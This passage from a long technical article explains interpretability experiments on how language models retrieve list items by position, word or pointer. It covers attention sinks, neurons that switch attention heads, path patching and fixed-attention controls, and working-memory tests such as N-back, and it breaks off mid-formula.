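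Reflexive retrieval solves a problem that arises because attention only runs backwards. Suppose a prompt says that Tim loves tea, then asks "Who loves tea?" "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model can't store the word "tea" at the token "Tim". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea" and follow that pointer when the question mentions tea.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran ten tasks on two of the models and two of those tasks on the other seven. With twenty groups in the prompt, positional retrieval almost entirely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Lexical retrieval was more common there when the answer came last in its group, and reflexive retrieval when it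 came first.

The position signal seems to become less precise in the middle of the list, but it doesn't vanish. Many answers that fitted none of the three predictions came from groups close to the patched position. Earlier studies that found strong evidence for positional retrieval used only two or three groups. To check whether longer prompts caused the decline, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until every prompt was the same length. The number of groups still accounted for most of the decline.

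They then built a simple formula to predict the patched model's output. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups *P*, *L* and *R*, the predicted logit for the item in group *i* is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i\mid P,\sigma_P^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on group *P*, so it also raises the logits of neighbouring groups. The curve is widest when *P* is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the logit of a single group. The weights come from fitting the formula to patching results for the 8,000 possible combinations of *P*, *L* and *R*, with some held back for testing.

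The formula's predicted probabilities matched the model's with an average score of 95%, where 100% means identical distributions. A formula that used position alone and put all the probability on group *P* scored 44%, less than the 50% for treating every group as equally likely. Part of that failure comes from assuming that the position signal is exact. When a bell curve replaced the single group, position alone scored between 69% and 84%, depending on where the answer stood in its group. These figures are for Gemma-2-2B on one task, though the results were similar for a second task and for Qwen2.5-7B. They are also averages over many runs, so the formula doesn't predict individual answers with 95% accuracy.

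### Pointer or answer?

With this prompt pair, an output of "pie" is ambiguous, because reflexive retrieval predicts "pie" and "pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt. If the model had already retrieved the answer by the patched layer, the patch would copy "pie" into the original run without involving a pointer.

To distinguish the two explanations, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual prompt so that Ann loves cod, which doesn't appear in the original prompt. The model should say "cod" if patching copies the answer, but not if it copies a pointer, because the original prompt contains no "cod" to point to. The model did not say "cod", as the pointer explanation predicts.

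The model might instead have retrieved "cod" and then suppressed it because the word wasn't in the prompt. Patching one layer later, when the model has already retrieved the answer, tests this possibility. With that patch, the model did say "cod", so it wasn't suppressing words missing from the prompt.

They also blocked attention from the last token to the item the pointer indicated. When they patched the earlier layer, the model could no longer retrieve that item, even though it was in the prompt. When they patched one layer later, blocking attention made no difference.

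The same ambiguity would affect the twenty neurons if the experimenter patched them too late. Values copied after retrieval could contain the word itself, even if the model found the word by its position. The experimenter should therefore compare layers before and after retrieval, and also use different words in the two lists.

Unlike these tasks, the question about the third word mentions no word from the list, so the model can't answer by simple lexical retrieval. *The Position Curse* (2026) tests models including Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.4 on questions of this type, such as "What item is at the 3rd position from the beginning?", and on questions that count back from the end. It reports that language models struggle to locate the last few items in a list. In the experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, by contrast, the last groups were among the easiest to retrieve by position. A model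 may therefore represent an item's place reliably but still have trouble finding the item when the question gives its place as a number.

### How the choice of positional encoding changes the mix

The importance of position codes also depends on a model's architecture. All nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* apply RoPE in every layer, but many newer models are hybrids that vary their positional encoding between layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) used the same kind of prompt pairs to compare 13 models that apply RoPE throughout with nine hybrids. They counted how often each retrieval mechanism determined the answer across 29 tasks.

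Positional retrieval was the most common of the three kinds of retrieval in every standard RoPE model, while lexical or reflexive retrieval was the most common in every hybrid. The positional share of classified answers ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three 665-million-parameter models that other researchers had trained under the same conditions. The first attends to the whole text and uses RoPE in every layer. The second limits attention to the latest 128 tokens in half of its layers but keeps RoPE in every layer. The third has the same attention limits but no positional encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. The task was to name the box that holds a particular object, from a list of twenty.

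| Model | Positional retrieval | Lexical retrieval | Probe accuracy for place in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, full attention | 17.6% | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| RoPE, limited attention in half the layers | 19.4% | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| RoPE only in the layers with limited attention | 10.0% | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Limiting attention alone did not reduce positional retrieval, but limiting it and removing RoPE from the other layers nearly halved it. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the third model has trouble forming a consistent code for positions across the whole list, because its only explicit position information comes from layers that attend to a small part of the text. The lower probe accuracy fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

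The table also gives an example of the gap between sensitivity and use. In the third model, a probe could identify an item's place among the twenty with 83% accuracy, but the patched position determined the answer only 10% of the time. Position may still contribute to the other answers. The prompts deliberately set the mechanisms against one another, whereas in ordinary text they usually agree, and a weak position signal could still support the right answer. Another 20% of the model's answers fitted none of the three predictions, and some of these may have been near misses by positional retrieval.

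The shift away from position has mixed effects on performance. In one test, the model had to find a value by its four-word label among three similar labels. When the labels shared two words, the standard model, with RoPE and full attention, succeeded 84.6% of the time and the third model 57.4%. But on a task that required returning several values for the same label, the third model scored 80.8% and the standard model 35.0%. The comparison uses only one small training run per design, so these differences may not be the same size in larger models.

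## Neurons that change where the model attends

A position code can affect the answer only if another part of the model, usually an attention head, uses it. Neurons can also influence attention heads without encoding a position, for instance by making a head attend to nothing useful. If the twenty neurons work by attention modulation, replacing their activations moves attention away from "coat", and the lead falls because less information about the word reaches the last token.

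### From a neuron's output to an attention weight

At the current token, a head gives token *s* the weight

$$A_s = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad q = W_Q\,x,\qquad k_s = W_K\,x_s$$

where *x* is the residual stream at the current token, *x<sub>s</sub>* is the stream at token *s*, and *d* is the length of the query vector. The head then averages the values, *W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>s</sub>*, using these weights. The formula leaves out the rescaling of the stream before each layer and the rotation that RoPE applies.

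Because a neuron writes its output vector, *w*, to the stream, it can contribute to the queries, keys and values of every later head. If its activation at the current token changes by Δ*n*, the score of token *s* (the exponent in the formula) changes by

$$\Delta\text{score}_s = \Delta n\,\frac{(W_Q\,w)\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The neuron's contribution to the query moves attention only when it matches some keys better than others. If it matches every key equally well, all the scores rise by the same amount and the attention weights stay the same. At an earlier token, the same neuron instead changes that token's key, and therefore how much later tokens attend to that token. The neuron may also change the token's value, which affects what a head copies but not where the head attends.

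Because the weights sum to one, a token can lose attention even if nothing about it has changed. In this invented example, a neuron raises the score of the prompt's first token from 4 to 7:

| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Target, "coat" | 4 | 0.47 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Each of eight others | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 |

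Since *e*<sup>4</sup> is about 54.6 and *e*<sup>7</sup> about 1,097, the target's weight is 54.6/(54.6 + 54.6 + 8) before the change and 54.6/(1,097 + 54.6 + 8) after it. The target's key, value and score do not change, and it still receives about 55 times as much attention as any of the eight other tokens.

### Why heads attend to the first token

A head must always attend to some token, so when it has nothing useful to copy, it often puts most of its attention on the first token, which in many models is a special marker that begins every text. Researchers call a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning an *attention sink*. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token on a typical prompt.

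Barbero and colleagues also examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest and the first token's is the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere. They argue that attention sinks keep deep models from mixing information between tokens too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma's other representations if the first-token marker had been removed.

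If the first token's value is close to zero, attention to it acts as a volume control. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as

$$\text{head output} \approx (1 - A_{\text{first}})\sum_{s\neq\text{first}} \tilde{A}_s\,v_s$$

where *v<sub>s</sub>* is the value at token *s* and *Ã<sub>s</sub>* is its share of the attention that doesn't go to the first token. In the example, 1 − *A*<sub>first</sub> falls from 0.53 to 0.05. The head's output becomes about ten times smaller, but its composition doesn't change.

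Reducing a head's output does not favour any particular wrong word, whereas spreading its attention to the words beside "coat" does. If this head supplied the whole lead of 3.0 logits, raising the first token's attention score from 4 to about 6.3 would cut the lead to 0.6 and leave the errors evenly spread.

Some evidence suggests that models use sinks as switches because they have no better switch. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models whose heads had an explicit gate controlled by the current state of the residual stream. The sinks almost disappeared, with little effect on how well the models predicted text.

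However, the first token's value vector isn't always small. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) measured its length in a model that controls robots from images and instructions. In layer 1 the length was 0.73, compared with a median of 12.50 for image tokens, but in layer 0 it was 10.64, compared with a median of 20.43. Moving attention to the first token would therefore reduce a head's output much less in layer 0 than in layer 1.

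A head's average attention to the first token is also a poor guide to its importance on a given prompt. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with high average attention to the first token has little effect on performance. But a head like the one in Gemma could be inactive on most text and still matter whenever an apostrophe appears.

### Neurons that turn heads on and off

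Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this switch in GPT-2 medium. When the median head attends only to the first token, the vector it writes is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. They scored every pair of neuron and head by

$$h = (W_Q\,w)\cdot k_{\text{first}}$$

with *w* scaled to length one. This is the earlier formula for the change in score, applied to the first token and without the factors for activation and query length. A positive score suggests that the neuron turns the head down, and a negative score that it turns the head up.

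Gurnee and colleagues (2024) then tested neuron 3594 in layer 4, the highest-scoring neuron in that layer for head 0 in layer 5. They deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input at the current token and left its other effects alone. When the neuron had been active, the deletion made the head attend less to the first token and write a longer vector, so the neuron tends to reduce the head's output. They also found more neurons that reduce a head's output and more that increase it. Because they measured the head's attention and output rather than the model's predictions, their results show that neurons can control heads in this way, but not that a particular behaviour depends on it.

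Later research found neurons that act through the first token's key. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the attention sink in Llama-2-7B to two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and one or two neurons in an early MLP respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's residual stream. Setting these neurons to zero greatly reduced the norm of the token's residual stream. The paper also reports similar neurons in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral models.

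Sun and colleagues explain that such large values attract attention because the model rescales every token's stream to the same length before each attention layer. A few enormous values then leave the rest close to zero, so the first token's key is nearly identical on every prompt, and heads can learn queries that match it. But models can also form sinks without enormous values. With a different form of normalisation, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads have strong sinks, rose from 46% to 61%. A model with no MLPs had a ratio of 74%, so sinks don't require neurons either.

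GPT-2 creates its sink differently again. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that it depends on three things: a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, the first MLP's response to the position vector, and the weights that turn the result into a key. They measured the average attention to the first token from the second half of a text, after various changes:

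| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the constant from the queries | 0.251 |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the first token's word vector | 0.561 |

The sink therefore depends on the token's position rather than on the word. Many other models lack one or more of these ingredients and still develop sinks, so the neurons responsible for the sink in GPT-2 may have no counterpart in those models.

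Tokens other than the first can also become sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes middle-layer MLPs that cause this by writing vectors that point in the same direction as the first token's. The longer the vector, the more attention the token attracts. A model may still use tokens as sinks even when it has a built-in sink. In a test described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), an extra learned sink absorbed attention in some heads, while other heads continued to use the first token.

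These findings point to a weakness in the original experiment, which replaced the twenty neurons' activations at every token, including the first. A neuron that creates the sink is very active at the first token and nearly silent elsewhere, so its average activation is small. Replacing its first-token activation with that average would weaken the sink and could shift attention in heads throughout the model. The model would get worse at naming the third word, but probably at many other tasks too. The researcher should repeat the patch but leave activations at the first token unchanged. If the lead no longer falls, the neurons' effect depended on the sink rather than on anything specific to the list.

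### Tracing the route with path patching

Comparing attention weights before and after a patch reveals whether attention moved, but not how the neurons moved it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* for this purpose. It changes what one component receives from another while leaving the sender's other effects alone. To test the route from the twenty neurons to the query of one later head, a researcher would:

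1. Run the model on the original prompt and a counterfactual prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the neurons' counterfactual activations, while holding all other heads' outputs at their original values. Record the query that the chosen head computes.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond. Measure the change in the lead of "coat".

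The same procedure works for keys and values:

| Where the altered signal goes | What a large fall in the lead supports |
|---|---|
| Queries at the last token | The neurons help specify what to look for, or turn the head up or down |
| Keys at the listed words | The neurons help label the words so that a query can find them |
| Key at the first token | The neurons control the strength of the sink |
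| Values at the listed words | The neurons affect the content that heads copy, not where they attend |
| Logits, without passing through a later head | The neurons affect the answer without changing attention |

Wang and colleagues used the method to find out why GPT-2's name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" in the indirect-object task. They patched the path from every earlier head to the name movers' queries and found four heads with a large effect. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then separated two signals in the four heads' output, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. Both affected attention, but the position signal had the larger effect. The four heads therefore carry information about position and also change where the name movers attend.

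Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching can't. In the first, neuron A affects the answer only through head B. In the second, A raises the logit of "coat" directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these look identical under ordinary patching of A. Only the second arrangement has a direct path from A to the output, so patching that path distinguishes them.

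A path with a large effect may carry more than the expected signal. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) tested a standard account of *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Nathan" and later a lone "N", an induction head attends to the "athan" after the earlier "N" and copies it. In the simplest account, the query contains the current token, the value contains the token to copy, and the key contains the token before it.

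They replaced everything else that reached each input of two induction heads in a small model without MLPs. A score of 100% would mean that the account fully explains the heads' effect on the model's predictions, and 0% that it does no better than assuming the heads don't matter:

| Input restricted to the simple account | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% |
| Key | 53.3% |
| Query | 48.7% |
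| All three | 28.2% |

The account correctly describes part of the mechanism, but most of the effect depends on additional information in the queries, keys and values. A researcher who found that the twenty neurons act through queries would still have to determine what the neurons add to those queries.

Paths also differ from token to token. Suppose the neurons raise the keys at both "coat" and "river". The change at "coat" increases the lead and the change at "river" reduces it, so the two effects could sum to zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such cancellation misleads automated searches. It ranked connections between components in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, with and without cancellation across tokens. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists based on different samples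 of prompts.

Their remedy is to score the connections between each pair of tokens separately. They recompute a head's output with one value, key or query vector changed, then use the slope of the metric to estimate the effect on the answer. Changing a value leaves the attention weights fixed, while changing a key or query affects the output only through the weights. On a task about completing years, the resulting circuits were as faithful to the model as those from a search that ignored position, and they had far fewer connections. The scores are approximations, so exact path patching is a useful check on the most important ones.

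### Holding attention fixed

Path patching tests only chosen connections, but patching twenty neurons may slightly change the attention of dozens of heads. To control for all these changes at once, the researcher saves every head's attention weights from an ordinary run, then patches the neurons while forcing later heads to use the saved weights. The neurons can still affect the values and later MLPs, but not where the model attends.

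Two variations give more detail. One restores the saved weights in a single head and lets the others respond to the patch. The other runs the model with its neurons intact but inserts the attention weights from the patched run. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Activations of the twenty neurons | Attention weights in later heads | Lead of "coat" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 3.0 |
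| Averages | Free to respond | 0.6 |
| Averages | All from the ordinary run | 2.6 |
| Averages | One head's from the ordinary run, the rest free to respond | 2.1 |
| Ordinary | All from the patched run | 0.9 |

Here, most of the effect requires attention to change, since fixing the attention weights brings the lead back to 2.6. Restoring one head's weights recovers much of the lead, so that head is the main one to examine. The last row shows that the changed weights alone can cause most of the drop. If the lead had stayed near 0.6 with all the weights fixed, the effect would not have required the shift in attention, and the researcher would have to look for a route through values or MLPs.

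Both directions are worth testing because changed attention and another route might each lower the lead on its own, as in an OR gate. Like other patches, either test could also activate hidden pathways.

Other experiments have separated the two parts of attention in similar ways. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* compares setting the first token's value to zero, which preserves the attention weights, with hiding the token's key, which forces the attention onto other tokens. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) disrupts attention patterns instead of fixing them. To test whether certain heads' patterns help small Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, it changes only the matrices that produce queries and keys, either setting them to zero or returning them to their values at the start of training. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) forces heads to attend only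 to the first token, which largely switches them off, and measures how later neurons respond.

None of these tests identifies the information that changes attention. Both a position code in the keys and neurons that only turn a head up would pass the fixed-attention test. Separating the two requires the shifted-position test, because turning a head up or down doesn't make the model choose "tiger".

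### When attention moves but performance doesn't improve

A patch that changes both attention and the answer still needs the fixed-attention test, because one change may not have caused the other. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) provides evidence against assuming that it did. The paper starts from the idea that function words and punctuation, such as "of", "the" and commas, help a model carry information across a sentence. If they do so by attracting attention, giving them more attention should help the model use earlier text.

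Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer. With the largest constant, average attention to them rose by 16–24% at a distance of five tokens. The effects on performance did not match the prediction:

| Model | Runs with different random samples | Effect on use of earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
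| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better at short distances, worse at long ones, about zero overall |

OPT-1.3B was the most favourable case for the idea. At 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions damaged its predictions more than replacing the same number of other words. The prepositions seemed to matter, but extra attention to function words did not help overall.

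In a separate experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. They conclude that function words contribute through the information their residual streams hold rather than through how much attention they receive. However, they inserted the random words at random places, so part of the difference may come from the location.

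The null results are also limited, because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. The intervention may have increased attention less at the longer distances where they also looked for benefits. The evidence of harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B comes from only two runs.

Another part of their argument is less convincing. They tested whether models that lose more attention with distance are worse at retrieving a name from among similar facts. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above all three distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA's attention falls more steeply with distance, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention mattered, yet they present the result as the opposite of what attention loss would predict. Only two models performed above chance, so the comparison can't settle the question either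 way.

The redistribution experiment still shows that attention can increase measurably without improving behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether one head's attention to one word matters, since adding the same constant everywhere could help some heads and harm others. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing the queries of a few specific heads redirected their attention and greatly reduced the right name's lead. For the twenty neurons, an average over all heads could likewise miss a large change in the one head that copies "coat", or reflect a change in heads that do not affect the answer.

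## Neurons whose disruption damages working memory

Even if a head attends to "coat", the model can answer wrongly if the head copies a poor record of the word or later layers don't use that record properly. If the working-memory explanation is right, the twenty neurons help the model keep the seven words available, and replacing their activations damages the model's record of those words.

### Memory in a model that can look back

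In people, working memory is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them. A transformer doesn't need such a limited store, because attention can reach any earlier token at every step. But it still has to keep the listed words distinct, so that the record of "coat" doesn't blend with those of "river" and "spoon". It then has to retrieve the right word and base its answer on it.

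Patching MLP neurons probably damages what the layers add to the vector for "coat", such as a link between the word and its place in the list. Researchers call this kind of link a binding. The patch doesn't delete "coat" itself from the residual stream at its own token, because the word's vector enters the stream before the first layer.

Language models can recall only a limited number of bindings at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters on prompts that assign tasks to entities and then ask for one entity's task. For each model, they recorded the number of bindings at which recall first fell below the midpoint between its recall of a single binding and chance. This number ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test could measure, in the 29 models that could recall a single binding.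 *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, accuracy also falls steadily as outdated information builds up in the prompt.

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained models on working-memory tasks, and none solved them perfectly. The transformer architecture doesn't impose this limit, since a two-layer transformer they trained did solve the tasks perfectly. They found that pretrained models represent several items in overlapping ways, so recalling one requires suppressing the others.

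### Memory loss or general damage?

Removing certain neurons ruins a model's performance on every task, including tasks that test memory. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest sets of such neurons. In one 70-billion-parameter model, they set three neurons to zero one after another and asked for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. With all three disabled, the model scored zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

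Zeroing as many as 1,000 random neurons did far less harm. A researcher who tested only list recall and used random neurons as the control might therefore conclude that the three neurons store the list. Qin and colleagues use "neuron" for units in several parts of the network, but the same mistake is possible with MLP neurons.

One check is to vary the memory load. If the neurons help the model remember the list, the damage should grow with the number of words, but general damage should appear even with a single word. These invented figures give the accuracy of a model that names a requested word, where guessing from a pool of 25 words would succeed 4% of the time:

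| Words in the list | Ordinary run | Patched, memory damage | Patched, general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With seven words, the two patches are indistinguishable. Ravulapalli and Chadha use a measure that separates them:

$$r(K) = \frac{R(K) - c}{R(1) - c}$$

where *R(K)* is recall with *K* items and *c* is chance. General damage lowers *R*(1) but barely changes *r*(7), which is 0.97 in the ordinary run and 0.96 in the last column. Memory damage lowers *r*(7) to 0.58.

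Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researcher should vary the number of items and the number of tokens separately, for example by adding filler to short lists. Even then, a patch could do more harm on longer lists by weakening a position code rather than by damaging content, because positions can be harder to tell apart when there are more of them. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, a probe distinguished the positions of the middle groups less well as the number of groups rose from 5 to 20.

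A disruption that impairs only demanding memory tasks may not have removed a memory store either. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 items, with one task requiring recall of the whole list and another only the last few items. They then disrupted the attention layers that had strong attention sinks. Recall of whole lists got worse, especially in the GPT-2 models, but recall of the last few items did not change significantly. The sink token carries little content, so this selective effect is not evidence that the disrupted layers store the list. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that a strong causal effect may instead reveal an important step in a distributed process.

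Retrieval is one such step. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recalled lists in order. After recalling one item, it went on to the next with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28. Removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But induction heads copy information from earlier tokens, so the model may have lost its means of retrieving the next item rather than the item itself.

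### Random changes of the same size

Patching twenty random neurons lowered the lead of "coat" only from 3.0 to 2.9 logits, but that control has a weakness. If the random neurons' activations rarely stray far from their averages, replacing them hardly changes the residual stream. A large change might do harm whatever its direction. At each token, the patch on the chosen neurons changes the MLP's output by

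$$\Delta m = W_{out}(\bar{n} - n)$$

where *n̄* is the same as *n* except that the twenty neurons have their average values. A fairer control adds a random vector of the same length as Δ*m* to the stream at the same token.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports this kind of control for a patch that repairs errors. The experiment used 72 altered prompts on which a language model failed. Moving the model's state at layer 54 halfway towards its state on the unaltered prompt raised the right answer's margin by 2.153 and corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random changes of the same length raised the margin by 0.013 and corrected 2.78%. The repair therefore depended on the direction of the change. Each prompt had its own direction, so the result does not show that one direction works for all of them.

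*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some larger Qwen models drifted towards English after random changes of the same size as the intended one. Researchers therefore have to compare the effect of the intended change with that of a random one, rather than assume that the random one has no effect.

In other cases a random control is too easy to beat. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random subspace of 19 dimensions captures less than 4% of a given vector's squared length on average, so random changes mostly miss whatever the model uses. A patch that does more harm than a random change must affect something the model depends on, but that could be the sentence's grammar rather than the stored words.

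A probe can test whether information about the listed words remains after patching. The researcher trains the probe on ordinary runs to identify the words from the residual stream, then applies it to patched runs. If it still identifies "coat" where the model has to use the word, the patch has not destroyed that information, and the problem is more likely in how the model retrieves or uses it. If the probe fails, the patch may have destroyed the information or only changed its form, so the researcher should also train a new probe on patched runs.

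### The N-back experiments

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) combined patching, probes and attention measurements to find where memory fails. The experiments used the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. A person sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier, called the target. In 2-back, the last letter of "t, k, t" is a match. Mistakes are most common on *lures*, letters that appeared recently but at the wrong distance, such as three places back in 2-back.

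Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved examples and a sequence of 24 letters. The model had to follow each letter with "m" for a match or "-" for no match. The prompt gave the correct answers for all earlier letters, so one mistake couldn't cause another.

The measure of performance was sensitivity, or *d′*, which describes how well the model separates matches from non-matches. The usual formula is

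$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the proportion of matches that the model classifies as matches, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of non-matches that it classifies as matches. The function *z* converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 0.81 and a false-alarm rate of 0.23 give a *d′* of 0.88 − (−0.74), or about 1.6. A model that guesses has a *d′* of zero, however often it outputs "no match".

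Median *d′* fell from 2.57 at *N* = 1 to 0.91 at *N* = 4 and 0.52 at *N* = 6. In 2-back, the models reported a match on a median of 79% of lures one place from the target, but only 4% of other non-matches. People's errors follow a similar pattern.

Gong searched for the attention heads responsible by denoising one head at a time, using pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that the right answer changed. In the 2-back task, denoising the most important head alone recovered 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

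Gong then replaced the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages. Sensitivity fell in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *N*, by a median of 0.93. The analysis covered *N* = 2 to 4 and left out two combinations in which the intact model was close to guessing. Replacing ten random heads from the same layers had a median effect of zero, but in the smallest model it lowered sensitivity by more than 1.0 in both usable tests, presumably because that model has few heads.

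### Two explanations for the errors

The patching result fits two accounts of why the models make mistakes. On the *precision account*, attention isn't sharp enough to pick out the target from its neighbours, so the model reads the wrong letter. On the *interference account*, attention finds the target, but the letters of other recent items get mixed into the decision. The ten heads are necessary in both cases, so replacing their outputs can't distinguish the two accounts.

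Averaging attention over all trials doesn't help either, so Gong looked at the trials on which the models failed. Attention counted as on target if the target's line of the prompt received at least as much as either neighbouring line. When the models missed a real match, the five most important heads were off target in a median of only 16%, 7% and 8% of cases at *N* = 2, 3 and 4. When attention was on target, the heads' outputs sometimes already favoured the wrong answer. In other cases they favoured the right one, and the error arose in later layers.

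Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an exception to the pattern in the medians. Its attention was off target on 68% of misses at *N* = 2 and 51% at *N* = 3. The identified heads also matter less in that model, so other heads may contribute more. Either way, the evidence that attention finds the target on most errors comes mainly from the smaller models.

Lures produced the opposite pattern. When a model wrongly classified a lure as a match, the heads attended more to a neighbouring line than to the target in 91–96% of cases. This does not necessarily support the precision account, because the heads appear to attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on these trials the copy is at the lure. The model could avoid treating that copy as a match if it had information about how far back the copy was.

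A probe found that it did. Gong trained probes to tell matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter, and scored them by the probability that a random match ranks above a random lure. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| | *N* = 2 | *N* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Best probe of the model's activations | 1.00 | 0.98 |
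| Lure errors that the probe identified as lures | 95% | 86% |

These figures are medians across the models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 models at *N* = 3, where the probe identified only 53–69% of the lure errors. Later layers may also be unable to use information that a probe can find, so Gong changed the models' activations to test each account directly.

### Sharper attention against less interference

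If blurred attention causes the errors, sharpening it should help. Gong divided the attention scores of the top three heads by 0.67, which raises the weight of the strongest tokens. A target with 2.7 times the weight of its neighbour would then have about 4.4 times the weight. To test the interference account, Gong found the 19 directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 letters used in the task. The intervention removed half of each earlier item's component along those directions at every layer, but left the target alone:

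$$h \leftarrow h - \tfrac{1}{2}\,UU^{\top}(h - \mu)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at a token, *μ* is its average, and the columns of *U* are the 19 directions. The items keep their positions, but it becomes less clear which letter each distractor was.

| Change to the model | Median change in *d′* |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
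| Do the same with 19 random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |

Removing distractor content helped in 42 of 43 cases. The median false-alarm rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.83. In Qwen2.5-14B, *d′* at *N* = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above the unmodified model's 2.42 on the easier 2-back task.

The control with random directions shows that the benefit doesn't come from changing just any 19 dimensions of the stream. The control that removes the target's letter shows that the same directions carry information the model needs, so deleting letters isn't helpful in itself.

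A simple formula explains why removing interference can help so much. Let *S* be the separation between matches and non-matches that comes from the target, *β* the shift in that separation caused by distractors, and *σ<sub>D</sub>* and *σ<sub>z</sub>* the spread due to distractors and other noise. Removing a fraction *α* of the distractors' content gives

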